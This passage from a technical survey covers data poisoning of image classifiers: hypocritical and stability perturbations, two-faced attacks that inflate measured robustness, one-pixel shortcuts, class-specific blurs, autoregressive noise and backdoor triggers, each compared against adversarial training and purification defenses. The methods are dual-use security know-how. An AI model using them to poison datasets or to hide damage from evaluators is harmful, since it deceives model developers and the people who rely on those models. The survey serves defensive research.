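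The poison that exploits this gap is the hypocritical perturbation. The poisoner trains a source model $f'$ on clean data, freezes it, and pushes every picture towards its own correct class:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon_p} L\big(f'(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

It uses the same method as the per-picture poison "towards the correct class" in the 2021 tests, where the small gain in clean accuracy seemed to benefit the defender.

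### Why training at the poison budget fails

We can explain the failure with the two-Gaussian model and the shrinkage rule. The model has one strong feature with mean 1 and many weak features with mean $\eta$. The poison and training budgets are both $\epsilon$.

An error-maximizing poisoner subtracts $\epsilon$ from every mean. Training then gives the weak features zero weight, as before, if $\epsilon \ge \eta/2$. The strong feature keeps a weight of $1-2\epsilon$, which is positive if $\epsilon < 1/2$, so the defender still gets the robust classifier.

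A hypocritical poisoner adds $\epsilon$ instead, giving $1+\epsilon$ and $\eta+\epsilon$. Adversarial training then subtracts $\epsilon$, leaving weights of exactly $1$ and $\eta$, the same weights that standard training finds on clean data. The poison therefore cancels the effect of adversarial training completely for any $\epsilon$.

With the earlier numbers ($\sigma = 1$, $\eta = 0.01$, 30,000 weak features and $\epsilon = 0.02$), the hypocritical means are 1.02 for the strong feature and 0.03 for each weak one, and the classifier's weights are 1 and 0.01. Its clean accuracy is 97.7%. A test-time attacker can lower the strong feature's mean to 0.98 and flip each weak one to $-0.01$, which makes the classifier's mean output $0.98 - 30{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = -2.02$. The output's standard deviation is 2, so the robust accuracy is $\Phi(-1.01)$, or 15.6%. Adversarial training on clean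 data would have given 84.1% clean accuracy and 83.6% robust accuracy.

With less noise ($\sigma = 1/3$), the poison cuts robust accuracy from 99.8% to 0.1%, but clean accuracy is above 99.8% with or without the poison.

The defender can't see this in the poisoned data. For $\sigma = 1$, the classifier correctly labels 97.7% of the poisoned examples even under the worst perturbation of size 0.02. A defender who holds out part of the poisoned set for validation would therefore measure a robust accuracy of 97.7%, while the true figure is 15.6%. Theorem 1 holds here with equality because the clean accuracy is also 97.7%.

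The error-maximizing shift is harmless only because this model has no features of medium strength. The same shift lowers robust accuracy from 87.8% to 83.6% in the variant that illustrated entangled features, with 4,000 features of mean 0.03.

### How large the training budget has to be

A defender can make the classifier ignore the weak features by training with a larger budget. These features have a poisoned mean of $\eta + \epsilon$, so their weight reaches zero when the training budget is $\epsilon + \eta$. Tao and colleagues prove that this budget gives the robust classifier and that any smaller one leaves some weight on every weak feature. The table continues the numerical example and gives both accuracies in percent, with robust accuracy measured at a perturbation budget of 0.02.

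| Training budget | Weight of strong feature | Weight of each weak feature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 1.000 | 0.010 | 97.7 | 15.6 |
| 0.025 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 97.1 | 34.5 |
| 0.029 | 0.991 | 0.001 | 90.0 | 74.8 |
| 0.030 | 0.990 | 0 | 84.1 | 83.6 |
| 0.040 | 0.980 | 0 | 84.1 | 83.6 |

The damage fades gradually as the training budget approaches $\epsilon + \eta$, so a defender who falls slightly short still recovers most of the robustness. Clean accuracy falls as robustness rises, so anyone who picks the budget by clean accuracy will pick the one in the table that gives the least robustness.

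For real pictures nobody knows $\eta$, but a budget of $2\epsilon$ is enough for any data and any poison of size $\epsilon$. The proof resembles that of Theorem 1. Let $x + \delta$ be the poisoned copy of a clean picture $x$. An adversary with a radius of $2\epsilon$ can spend up to $\epsilon$ on stepping back to $x$, and still has $\epsilon$ left to attack from there:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|\le 2\epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta+\zeta),y\big) \;\ge\; \max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta-\delta+\xi),y\big) \;=\; \max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x+\xi),y\big).$$

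Summed over the training set, the adversarial loss at $2\epsilon$ on the poisoned pictures is at least the adversarial loss at $\epsilon$ on the clean ones. In the colour example, a defender who trains at 16/255 around the poisoned value of 128 searches from 112 to 144, which includes the whole range from 112 to 128.

The two rules are consistent because an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can cancel any feature whose mean $\eta$ is at most $\epsilon$, and $\epsilon + \eta$ is then at most $2\epsilon$. In the numerical case $\eta$ is half of $\epsilon$, so 1.5 times the poison budget is enough. In the Gaussian model, training at $2\epsilon$ on hypocritical data gives every feature the same weight as training at $\epsilon$ on clean data, because the extra $\epsilon$ cancels what the poisoner added. On clean data, training at $2\epsilon$ would discard every feature with a mean between $\epsilon$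 and $2\epsilon$.

Tao and colleagues state that a budget of $2\epsilon$ is "sufficient to ensure" robustness at $\epsilon$, but the inequality only bounds the robust loss from above, and that bound may be high. By the triangle-inequality argument used earlier for clean risk, the ideal defender's robust risk at $\epsilon$ is at most the lowest adversarial risk that any model achieves on clean data at $3\epsilon$. For a poison of 8/255, that radius is 24/255, where even good models classify few pictures correctly.

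The inequality also applies only to the training pictures, and robustness carries over to new pictures much less well than clean accuracy does. Even without poison, the network that Wang and colleagues trained was nearly 20 points less robust on test pictures than on training pictures. Evidence for enlarging the budget therefore has to come from experiments.

### Results at equal budgets

For CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 source model for 10 epochs at only 2/255, then computed the poison with 100 PGD steps per image. The defender trained a new ResNet-18 at 8/255 with 10-step PGD. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs, with robust accuracy measured at 8/255 against 20-step PGD and against AutoAttack.

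| Poison | Clean accuracy | Robust (PGD) | Robust (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.17 | 50.63 | 46.99 |
| L2C | 81.25 | 48.25 | 44.79 |
| Error-minimizing | 83.67 | 50.74 | 47.25 |
| NTGA | 82.99 | 49.17 | 45.36 |
| Error-maximizing | 77.35 | 49.95 | 46.13 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 85.63 | 35.40 | 33.09 |
| Hypocritical | 88.07 | 37.61 | 35.44 |
| Hypocritical, averaged over transformations | 87.60 | 34.89 | 32.79 |

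L2C, error-minimizing noise, NTGA and the error-maximizing poison lower robust accuracy by at most about two points. The hypocritical perturbation lowers it by more than eleven points and raises clean accuracy by six. Both changes are in the same direction as in the Gaussian model, but the effect is much smaller. In that model, the poison made the defender learn the standard classifier. Here, the poisoned network keeps 35% robust accuracy, while a standard network would have 0%. Presumably a single small perturbation can't strengthen every non-robust feature in an image at once.

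Robust error-minimizing noise reduces robustness about as much, although Fu and colleagues designed it to lower clean accuracy and never measured robustness. It no longer lowers clean accuracy when the defender trains at 8/255, so a defender who checked only clean accuracy would conclude that the noise had stopped working. Tao and colleagues rank their own method above it based on AutoAttack results, but the gap of 0.3 points is within the variation between runs, and the older noise lowers robust accuracy more under two of the other attacks they tried. Their method is clearly faster, taking 36 minutes to compute against 22.5 hours for the older noise.

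The source model should be slightly robust. An ordinary one produced a much weaker poison, and 2/255 was the best radius tested. The idea came from the Gaussian model, where the standard classifier withstands perturbations smaller than $\eta$, so the features worth strengthening are those that survive a small perturbation but not a large one.

To check that the poisoned network relies on non-robust features, Tao and colleagues repeated the relabelling test of Ilyas and colleagues, using the poisoned network to compute the perturbations. A new classifier trained on the relabelled pictures reached 56.77% accuracy on the original test set, compared with 27.46% when a network trained on clean data supplied the perturbations. The poisoned network had evidently learned many more non-robust features that also predict the class of ordinary pictures than the clean one had.

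The damage carries over to other datasets. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 50.50% to 35.43% on SVHN, from 24.30% to 18.74% on CIFAR-100 and from 18.54% to 12.53% on TinyImageNet, while clean accuracy rose each time. The error-maximizing poison from the same source model was also somewhat harmful, although the theorem for the simple model suggests it would be harmless. On SVHN it lowered robust accuracy to 42.48% and clean accuracy from 93.95% to 87.50%.

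The poison also transfers between architectures. When computed on a ResNet-18, it lowered the robust accuracy of five other networks by 12 to 14 points under the 20-step attack. One of them was a DenseNet-121, whose clean accuracy had barely dropped under robust unlearnable examples.

A later study used stability attacks with a poison budget of 8/255 and a training budget of 4/255. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that on CIFAR-100, larger hypocritical perturbations lower robust test accuracy further. They also narrow the gap between robust accuracy on the poisoned training set and on new data poisoned in the same way, which means the model generalizes well to the poisoned distribution.

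### Mixtures with clean data

This poison does little when the attacker controls only part of the dataset. The table gives robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 against the 20-step attack, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Share poisoned | Clean part alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30.65 (63.90) | 41.51 (87.49) |
| 80% | 37.99 (70.99) | 43.66 (88.30) |
| 60% | 44.95 (77.11) | 46.98 (86.46) |
| 40% | 47.17 (80.33) | 49.20 (85.29) |
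| 20% | 49.78 (81.60) | 50.56 (82.72) |

With 20% of the pictures poisoned, robust accuracy is practically the same as on fully clean data (50.63%). At every poisoning rate, the defender does better by keeping the poisoned pictures than by deleting them. Tao and colleagues consider an attack effective if the poisoned pictures add little to what the clean ones provide, but at 80% and 90% poisoned they add 6 and 11 points of robustness. The poison therefore suits someone who releases a whole dataset.

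### Training at 14/255

Tao and colleagues then raised the training budget on the fully poisoned CIFAR-10 set. Robustness was highest with a budget of 14/255 for ordinary adversarial training and MART, and 12/255 for TRADES. These budgets are 1.75 and 1.5 times the poison budget, within the range the theorems suggest.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Robust (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 88.07 | 35.44 |
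| Same, with Gaussian smoothing | 83.95 | 40.07 |
| Same, with Cutout | 88.26 | 37.61 |
| Adversarial training at 14/255 | 80.00 | 48.63 |
| TRADES at 12/255 | 79.63 | 47.83 |
| MART at 14/255 | 77.29 | 47.67 |

Smoothing the images or cutting patches out of them (Cutout) recovers only a little robust accuracy. Adversarial training at 14/255 brings it to 48.63%, slightly above the 46.99% from training at 8/255 on clean data.

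The first drawback Tao and colleagues acknowledge is that the larger budget lowers clean accuracy, here from 88.07% to 80.00%. Most of this drop is the loss of a gain that the poison had provided. The result is only about two points below the 82.17% that ordinary adversarial training reaches on clean data. This is close to the Gaussian model's prediction that a larger budget causes no extra loss of accuracy on hypocritical data.

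The other drawbacks are harder to avoid. Each candidate budget needs its own adversarial training run, and comparing the results requires clean images because robust accuracy on poisoned images is misleading. Tao and colleagues also warn that adversarial training with large budgets may need much more data to work well.

Training at up to twice the poison budget is sound advice against hypocritical perturbations, but a defender may not know which poison they have, or whether they have one. On clean data and against entangled features, doubling the training budget from 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by many points.

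### Hiding the damage from a robustness test

A defender with trustworthy clean images can detect a stability attack by measuring robust accuracy on them, which comes out at 35% instead of the normal 47%. An attacker who can also alter the test images can hide this drop.

The word "hypocritical" comes from work on perturbing test pictures. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2020) perturbed them towards their correct class so that a bad model would pass its evaluation. A ResNet-18 trained on data with 90% noisy labels scored 9.8% on clean CIFAR-10 test pictures and 100% on the perturbed ones, with perturbations of at most 8/255.

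Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Adversarially Trained Models against Two-faced Attacks*, extended the trick to robustness tests. They look for a change to the test picture that keeps the model right even after the evaluator's own attack:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \; \max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta+\xi),y\big).$$

This method applies the min-max step from robust error-minimizing noise to test images and a finished model. It made an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with a true robust accuracy of 51.72% appear to have 82.81%. In the comparisons, the apparent robustness of more robust models tended to be easier to inflate. Training with budgets from 12/255 to 20/255 again helped but left a substantial risk.

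Nobody seems to have combined the two attacks on one model. Zhou and colleagues included models trained on poisoned data, but their poison barely changed the true robust accuracy of ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 (51.13%), so they did not test a successful stability attack.

Some poisons would go undetected even in a properly run robustness test. In *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) perturbed 4% of CIFAR-10 by up to 16/255 to make a model adversarially trained at 2/255 misclassify one chosen picture. The attack worked in 62.5% of trials on a ResNet-18, while clean and robust accuracy on the validation set were almost the same as without poison. However, this poison is targeted and leaves the model's general robustness intact.

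### Deferred poisoning

He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Deferred Poisoning*, attack robustness by making the trained model's loss bend sharply around each picture, so that a small change to the picture raises the loss a lot. Write $H$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the colour values. The poisoner alternates between training a source model on clean and poisoned pictures together and updating the noise by

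$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon_p} \; L\big(f'(x+\delta),y\big) - \mathrm{tr}(H^\top H).$$

The first term is the hypocritical objective, and the second rewards curvature. Computing $H$ for one CIFAR-10 picture takes about 8 seconds, so He and colleagues instead compute the product of $H$ and a single vector, which takes about 0.008 seconds.

With a poison budget of only 3/255, a normally trained ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 81% to 76%. Its accuracy under a 1/255 PGD attack fell from 65% to 32%, and its accuracy on test images with random Gaussian noise fell from 60% to 41%. A robustness test at 8/255 would miss this damage, since standard models score zero there anyway. Clean accuracy fell by 14 points on a VGG-16, which a careful developer would notice, but by at most one point on three networks trained on TinyImageNet.

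This poison also works when some of the training data is clean. When He and colleagues poisoned 40% of CIFAR-10, the VGG-16's clean accuracy fell by only two points, but the average size of the smallest PGD perturbation that fooled it fell by about a quarter. Poisoning 20% had no such effect.

Adversarial training restores part of the lost robustness. He and colleagues measure robustness as the size of the smallest successful perturbation relative to the size of the image, so higher is better. For a ResNet-18 under PGD, this was 1.01% after standard training on clean data and 0.57% after standard training on poisoned data. On the poisoned data, adversarial training raised it to 0.78% and TRADES to 0.82%. Penalizing curvature during training raised it to 1.31%, but clean accuracy fell to 71%.

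These figures are weak evidence that the poison defeats adversarial training. He and colleagues don't state the training budget or report results for adversarial training on clean data. Their standard ResNet-18 also reaches only 81% on clean CIFAR-10, where other groups get about 94%, so the same training set-up may have weakened the defenses.

Certified defenses have a similar weakness. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote, which yields a radius within which the prediction provably can't change. The poison in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) keeps the labels correct and shrinks the average certified radius of one chosen class by more than 30%. The certificates are still valid for the poisoned model, but that model is less robust.

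## Perturbations outside the region the defender trains on

The guarantee in Theorem 1 applies when the defender's search region contains the clean original of every poisoned picture. Most of the poisons covered so far keep each colour value within a small distance of the original, so a defender can bring the originals into the region by increasing its radius. Other poisons change pictures in ways that the usual region doesn't cover at any useful training radius.

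### One pixel per class

*One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) repaints a single pixel in each picture, using the same colour and position throughout a class, so the pixel predicts the label perfectly. All ships might get a black pixel near the top left corner, and all frogs a yellow one on the right edge.

The poisoner looks for a repainting that is both large and consistent across the class. For class $k$, pixel position $p$ and colour $c$, the score is

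$$G_k(p,c) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{D}_k}\big[d(x)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{x\in\mathcal{D}_k}\big[d(x)\big]}, \qquad d(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \big|x_j(p) - c_j\big|,$$

where $x_j(p)$ is the pixel's value in colour channel $j$. If most ship pictures have bright sky in the corner, a black pixel there is a big change in nearly all of them and scores highly. Wu and colleagues allow only the eight colours in which each channel is either zero or at its maximum. With 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture, that gives 8,192 candidates per class. The search needs no source model and takes about 30 seconds.

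If a poisoner lowers a colour value from 200 to 0, a defender who trains at radius 8/255 searches only the values from 0 to 8, so the search stops 192 steps short of the original. A radius of 200/255 would include the original, but from 128/255 upwards the adversary can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. No $\ell_\infty$ radius therefore gives a useful guarantee against this poison. Theorem 1 also holds if distance means the number of changed pixels, so a defender could regain the guarantee by training against an adversary that may repaint any one pixel. The defender would have to suspect a single-pixel poison to choose that adversary.

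Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in several ways, including adversarial training with a budget of 8/255. Cutout blanks a random square of each training picture, and RandAugment applies random transformations such as rotations and colour changes. The pictures in the last column carry both the repainted pixel and error-minimizing noise. The figures are clean accuracy in percent.

| Training | Clean data | One pixel | One pixel and error-minimizing noise |
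|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.01 | 15.56 | 16.67 |
| Standard, Cutout | 94.77 | 61.68 | 24.38 |
| Standard, RandAugment | 94.91 | 71.18 | 39.62 |
| Standard, both | 94.86 | 79.70 | 33.85 |
| Adversarial | 82.72 | 11.08 | 10.61 |
| Adversarial, Cutout | 84.58 | 24.60 | 23.78 |
| Adversarial, RandAugment | 85.50 | 44.86 | 46.23 |

Adversarial training does slightly worse than standard training here, although in the same test it restored accuracy on error-minimizing noise alone to 83.02%. It also weakens defenses that work. Adding it to Cutout lowers accuracy on the one-pixel poison by 37 points, compared with 10 points on clean data.

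The shrinkage rule suggests why. The following calculation, which does not come from a paper, applies the rule to the two-Gaussian model with its earlier numbers ($\sigma = 1$ and 30,000 weak features of mean 0.01) plus a feature that is pure noise in clean data. The poisoner moves only this added feature, by 3 towards the label. Standard training gives it a weight of 3 and reaches 86.6% accuracy on clean data. Adversarial training at 0.02 again removes the weak features but leaves the false cue with a weight of 2.98. Accuracy falls to 62.3%, compared with 84.1% for the same training on clean data. A large, concentrated cue is a robust feature, so adversarial training keeps it while discarding weak but real features that could have offset it.

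Cutout and RandAugment help because they sometimes erase or move the pixel. Together they bring accuracy back up to 79.70% on the one-pixel poison, but they do little about noise spread over the whole picture, so the combined poison is much harder to undo. The highest accuracy against it in the table is 46.23%, about half of what standard training reaches on clean data.

### A different blur for each class

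*CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023) blurs the pictures with a different filter for each class. Each filter is a 3-by-3 grid of weights, with a 1 at a random position and random numbers between 0 and 0.3 in the other eight. Each pixel's new value is the weighted sum of itself and its eight neighbors, and the poisoner then divides the picture by its largest value to keep it in range. Poisoning CIFAR-10 takes about 11 seconds.

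The network learns which blur goes with which label. A ResNet-18 trained normally on these pictures reached 18.48% clean accuracy, but one trained on pictures that Sadasivan and colleagues had blurred with the same filter for every class reached 90.47%, so the blur itself does little damage. The network trained on class-specific blurs classified 99.91% of test pictures correctly when each had its own class's blur, and 2.53% when each had another class's blur.

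If the blur's centre weight is 1 and the other eight weights are all 0.15, their average, the weights sum to 2.2. Dividing by this sum keeps white areas white. A black pixel beside a straight white edge has three white neighbours, so its new value is $0.45/2.2 \approx 0.20$, a change of 52 steps out of 255. Flat areas hardly change and the object stays recognizable, but the values along its edges move far outside a radius of 8/255.

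Adding the same noise to every image in a class shifts the class's average image. Blurring also changes how strongly neighbouring pixels vary together, by a different amount in each class. Sadasivan and colleagues proved, for two Gaussian classes, that whatever filter the poisoner uses on one class, some filter for the other makes the best classifier for the blurred data less accurate on clean data. The result covers standard training, not adversarial training.

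For adversarial training there are only experiments. On clean CIFAR-10, training at 4/255 gives 89.51%. On the blurred version a ResNet-18 reached the following clean accuracies:

| Region | Training budget | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 4/255 | 44.40 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | 32.85 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 16/255 | 19.32 |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.25 | 39.05 |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.50 | 51.19 |
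| $\ell_2$ | 0.75 | 51.14 |

Adversarial training with a larger $\ell_\infty$ budget lowers accuracy further on the blurred data, and at 16/255 accuracy is back to the level of standard training, whereas raising the budget to 8/255 recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to Fu and colleagues' noise. The blur also works on the DenseNet-121 that resisted their noise, cutting its accuracy from 83.27% to 45.95% at 4/255.

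Sadasivan and colleagues then let the defender train against filters, the same general type of perturbation as the poison. In their deconvolution-based adversarial training, the inner step searches for one filter per class that, applied to the poisoned pictures, raises the loss most. With filters of width 3, 5 and 7, accuracy was 39.05%, 46.21% and 38.48%, no better than with the $\ell_2$ region. They attribute the failure to the defender not knowing the poisoner's filters. That can't be the whole explanation, because the defender in Theorem 1 doesn't know the poison either and only needs a region that contains its reversal. This region probably doesn't contain it, because undoing a small blur exactly generally takes a much larger filter, and the defense also limits the filter weights. The gradient search may also miss the worst filter. Sadasivan and colleagues chose the blur strength of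 0.3 partly because it was the lightest they tried that withstood this defense.

The blur loses most of its effect when some of the training data is clean. With 80% of CIFAR-10 blurred, adversarial training at 4/255 reached 84.34% accuracy, compared with 79.41% for training on only the clean 20%.

### Autoregressive noise

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, generate noise from a simple rule, without a source model or any other pictures. The poisoner fills the first two rows and columns of a grid with random numbers, then slides a 3-by-3 window across it. Each time, the last value in the window is a fixed combination of the other eight:

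$$x_t = \beta_1 x_{t-1} + \beta_2 x_{t-2} + \dots + \beta_8 x_{t-8}.$$

The coefficients $\beta$ depend on the class and the colour channel. Each image gets new random starting values, so two dog images get different noise that follows the same rule. The poisoner drops the random starting rows and columns and scales the noise to an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.

A filter whose weights are the eight coefficients and $-1$ outputs exactly zero everywhere on noise generated by that rule. Convolutional networks are built from such filters, so they can detect the rule easily. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues constructed by hand a three-layer network that perfectly separates the classes of noise. Under standard training, the poison cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.62% to 11.75%.

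Adversarial training undoes it, as these clean accuracies show:

| Training budget ($\ell_2$) | Clean data | Autoregressive noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 87.07 | 33.22 |
| 0.25 | 84.75 | 57.08 |
| 0.5 | 81.19 | 81.27 |
| 0.75 | 77.01 | 79.07 |

The clean originals lie at a distance of about 1, outside every region in the table, yet a budget of 0.5 removes all the damage. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, even an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255 removed nearly all of it. The norms are also mismatched for Fu and colleagues' noise, whose $\ell_2$ length can reach 1.74, but Sadasivan and colleagues reached 79.65% on it by training with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.75. Using a different norm from the defender's is therefore not enough to make a poison survive.

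The one-pixel poison is no larger than these in the $\ell_2$ norm. Repainting a pixel changes three values by at most 1 each on a scale from 0 to 1, so the norm is at most $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. It differs in how the change is spread. Autoregressive noise typically changes each of the 3,072 colour values by only about 5/255, so an $\ell_\infty$ adversary with a budget of 8/255 can cancel most of it. The same adversary can move the repainted pixel by an $\ell_2$ distance of only about 0.05. An $\ell_2$ adversary might do better because it could use its whole budget on that pixel, but the comparison by Wu and colleagues does not include an $\ell_2$ defender.

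### Fitting the region to the false cue

The MNIST-CIFAR images, in which the digit half predicts the label, are an extreme version of the same problem. The usual region for MNIST, an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, is too small to hide the digit. The adversary can darken a white stroke from 1 to 0.7 and lighten the black background from 0 to 0.3, but the digit stays clearly visible. The same radius is far too large for the vehicle, since 0.3 is about 76/255, more than nine times the usual budget for CIFAR. Training with it weakens the vehicle content and leaves the digit intact as a false cue.

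Tao and colleagues wrote $x_m$ for the digit half and $x_c$ for the vehicle half and used

$$\mathcal{B}(x) = \{x' : \|x_m - x'_m\|_\infty + \infty\cdot\|x_c - x'_c\|_\infty \le 1\}.$$

Because of the infinite factor, the vehicle cannot change at all, but the digit can, even from a zero to a one. The region therefore contains every version of a training picture with a different digit, so the argument behind Theorem 1 also bounds the loss on those versions. The table gives accuracy in percent on test pictures with randomized digits, where guessing gives 50%.

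| Network | Standard training | Usual region | Fitted region |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 49.1 | 51.6 | 91.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 88.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 48.8 | 49.2 | 90.8 |

The ranking reverses on ordinary MNIST-CIFAR test pictures, where the digit still matches the label. The VGG-16 scores 100% when trained with the usual region and 91.3% when trained with the fitted one. A defender who compared the two on held-out pictures from the same source would therefore choose the usual region, even though it is the one that fails.

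A defender who doesn't know where the false cue is has to guess the type of change as well as its size, and a larger budget can't fix a wrong guess about the type. The defender could let the adversary make several types of change at once, but each added type removes more real features along with the false ones. A poisoner can combine types too, as in the pictures with both a repainted pixel and error-minimizing noise.

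### Backdoors and targeted poisons

Backdoor triggers raise the same difficulty, because many of them are small patches that change pixels a lot. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that making a network more robust to adversarial examples made it more vulnerable to backdoors. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, found that this depends on the type of trigger. With a 3-by-3 checkerboard patch on 0.5% of CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ training strengthened the backdoor as the budget rose to 12/255, where the trigger worked every time. The trigger failed only at 16/255, when clean accuracy was about 70%. Spatial adversarial training, which shifts pixels instead of changing their values, cut the patch's success to 3.03% with 84.21% clean accuracy. For a faint picture blended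 over the whole image, $\ell_\infty$ training at 4/255 cut success from 98.47% to 4.56%, while spatial training worked poorly. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, found the same difference between patches and whole-image triggers at 8/255 and concluded that networks learn patches as robust features. Their defense first removes the training pictures whose predictions a small perturbation can't flip, which catches the patched ones, and then trains adversarially on the rest.

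The split doesn't hold in every case. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), adversarial training failed to weaken a backdoor whose trigger is itself an adversarial perturbation. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), adversarial training cut another backdoor's success rate from 100% to at most 5%. For defenders who don't know the trigger, Gao and colleagues combined $\ell_\infty$ training at 2/255 with spatial training. Across seven triggers on CIFAR-10, this lowered the average attack success rate from 97.24% to 2.44%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 94.41% to 81.60%.

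Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, simulate poisoning during training, mainly to stop targeted poisons. They split each batch at random into pretend poisons and pretend targets. They then use a few steps of a known poisoning attack to alter the poisons so that they would make the current model misclassify the targets, and train the model on both groups with the correct labels. The defense cut the success rate of gradient matching, a strong targeted attack, from 90% to 0% over 20 trials. In a harder test, where the defender retrains only the last layer, it cut another attack's success rate from 100% to 10% and left 88.64% clean accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 cut the success rate to 5% but left only 77.80% clean accuracy. Two defenses that filter out suspicious pictures stopped the attack completely with almost no loss of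 clean accuracy, though Geiping and colleagues chose this setting because it favours filters.

To train against patch backdoors, the defenders again had to guess what the trigger would look like. When they simulated it with patches of random noise, the attack's success rate fell from 69.89% to 29.77% for a noisy checkerboard trigger, but only from 79.68% to 66.06% for a small browser logo. When they used patches cut from other training images instead, both rates fell to about 26%.

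## What the defense costs, and what else works

Zhu and colleagues found that adversarial training at 8/255 on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy by about nine points, which nearly tripled its mistakes. Tao and colleagues measured a drop of twelve points in 2022. The drop is larger on harder datasets. Even at 4/255, Fu and colleagues measured drops of 5 points on CIFAR-10, 12 on CIFAR-100 and 14 on the first 100 classes of ImageNet.

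The search for the worst perturbation also takes time. Each PGD step needs one gradient computation per batch and the model update needs another, so training with ten steps takes eleven times as many gradient computations per epoch as standard training. Shorter schedules offset some of this. Zhu and colleagues trained adversarially for 100 epochs, compared with 200 for standard training. But a defender who doesn't know the poison budget has to repeat the run for each candidate radius, and testing four radii with ten steps takes 44 times as many gradient computations as one standard run of the same length. A one-step search only doubles the work of standard training, but it can fail catastrophically at large radii.

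### Checking for poison first

A defender with clean data accepts these drawbacks for no benefit, so a test for poison that takes little compute is useful. Zhu, Yu and Gao built one from the fact that many poisons make a dataset unusually easy to fit. A two-layer network fitted 57.33% of the clean CIFAR-10 training pictures, but at least 97% under each of six poisons, including robust error-minimizing noise. Their test treats a dataset as poisoned if the network fits more than 70% of it.

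Their other test shifts every colour value by half the full range, which ruins the real content of a picture but leaves most false cues usable. A network trained on the shifted pictures scores about 49% on held-out data if the dataset is clean, and over 90% if all of it is poisoned. When 60% of the pictures were poisoned, the scores were at least 73%. When 40% were poisoned, the scores fell to between 61% and 72%, too close to the threshold to rely on.

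Entangled features were not among the six poisons. They make the classes harder to separate, so a test that looks for suspiciously easy data would probably miss them.

### How the rivals work

The main alternatives to adversarial training all try to remove the poison or break the cue, then train in the ordinary way.

Image shortcut squeezing, by Zhuoran Liu, Zhengyu Zhao and Martha Larson, compresses the training pictures. JPEG splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern, rounding the finest ones most heavily. A small perturbation often falls below the rounding step and disappears. Converting the pictures to greyscale instead removes any cue that lies in the differences between colour channels.

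UEraser, by Tianrui Qin and colleagues, applies $K$ random combinations of strong transformations to each picture and trains on the version with the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{k \le K} L(\theta, T_k(x_i), y_i).$$

Adversarial training can use a few large transformations $T_k$, such as shuffling the colour channels, instead of a ball of small perturbations. When one of them removes a false cue that the network relies on, the loss is high, so the network keeps training on versions without that cue.

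Orthogonal projection targets linear cues. The defender trains a linear classifier on the poisoned pictures, takes the directions its weights point in, and subtracts each picture's component along them:

$$x' = x - QQ^\top x,$$

where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the weights. With ten classes this removes at most ten directions out of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 picture, so most of the content survives.

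Diffusion purification uses a model trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. The defender adds enough random noise to each picture to mask the poison, then uses the model to remove the noise. Autoencoder purification compresses each picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from it. The code can hold the main content but little of a faint pattern added on top.

### The same poisons under each defense

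Zhu and colleagues tested these defenses on fully poisoned CIFAR-10 with a poison budget of 8/255 and a ResNet-18. The table gives clean accuracy in percent, alongside the same laboratory's results for adversarial training at 8/255.

| Poison | Adversarial training | Compression | UEraser | Projection | Diffusion | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.10 | 82.71 | 93.28 | 88.82 | 89.15 | 93.29 |
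| Error-minimizing | 84.57 | 82.78 | 91.41 | 71.70 | 86.62 | 91.42 |
| NTGA | 84.22 | 80.84 | 93.39 | 78.14 | 85.13 | 89.21 |
| Autoregressive | 84.54 | 82.79 | 93.32 | 84.69 | 88.38 | 91.11 |
| Transferable | 84.10 | 82.61 | 92.60 | 85.28 | 88.72 | 91.49 |
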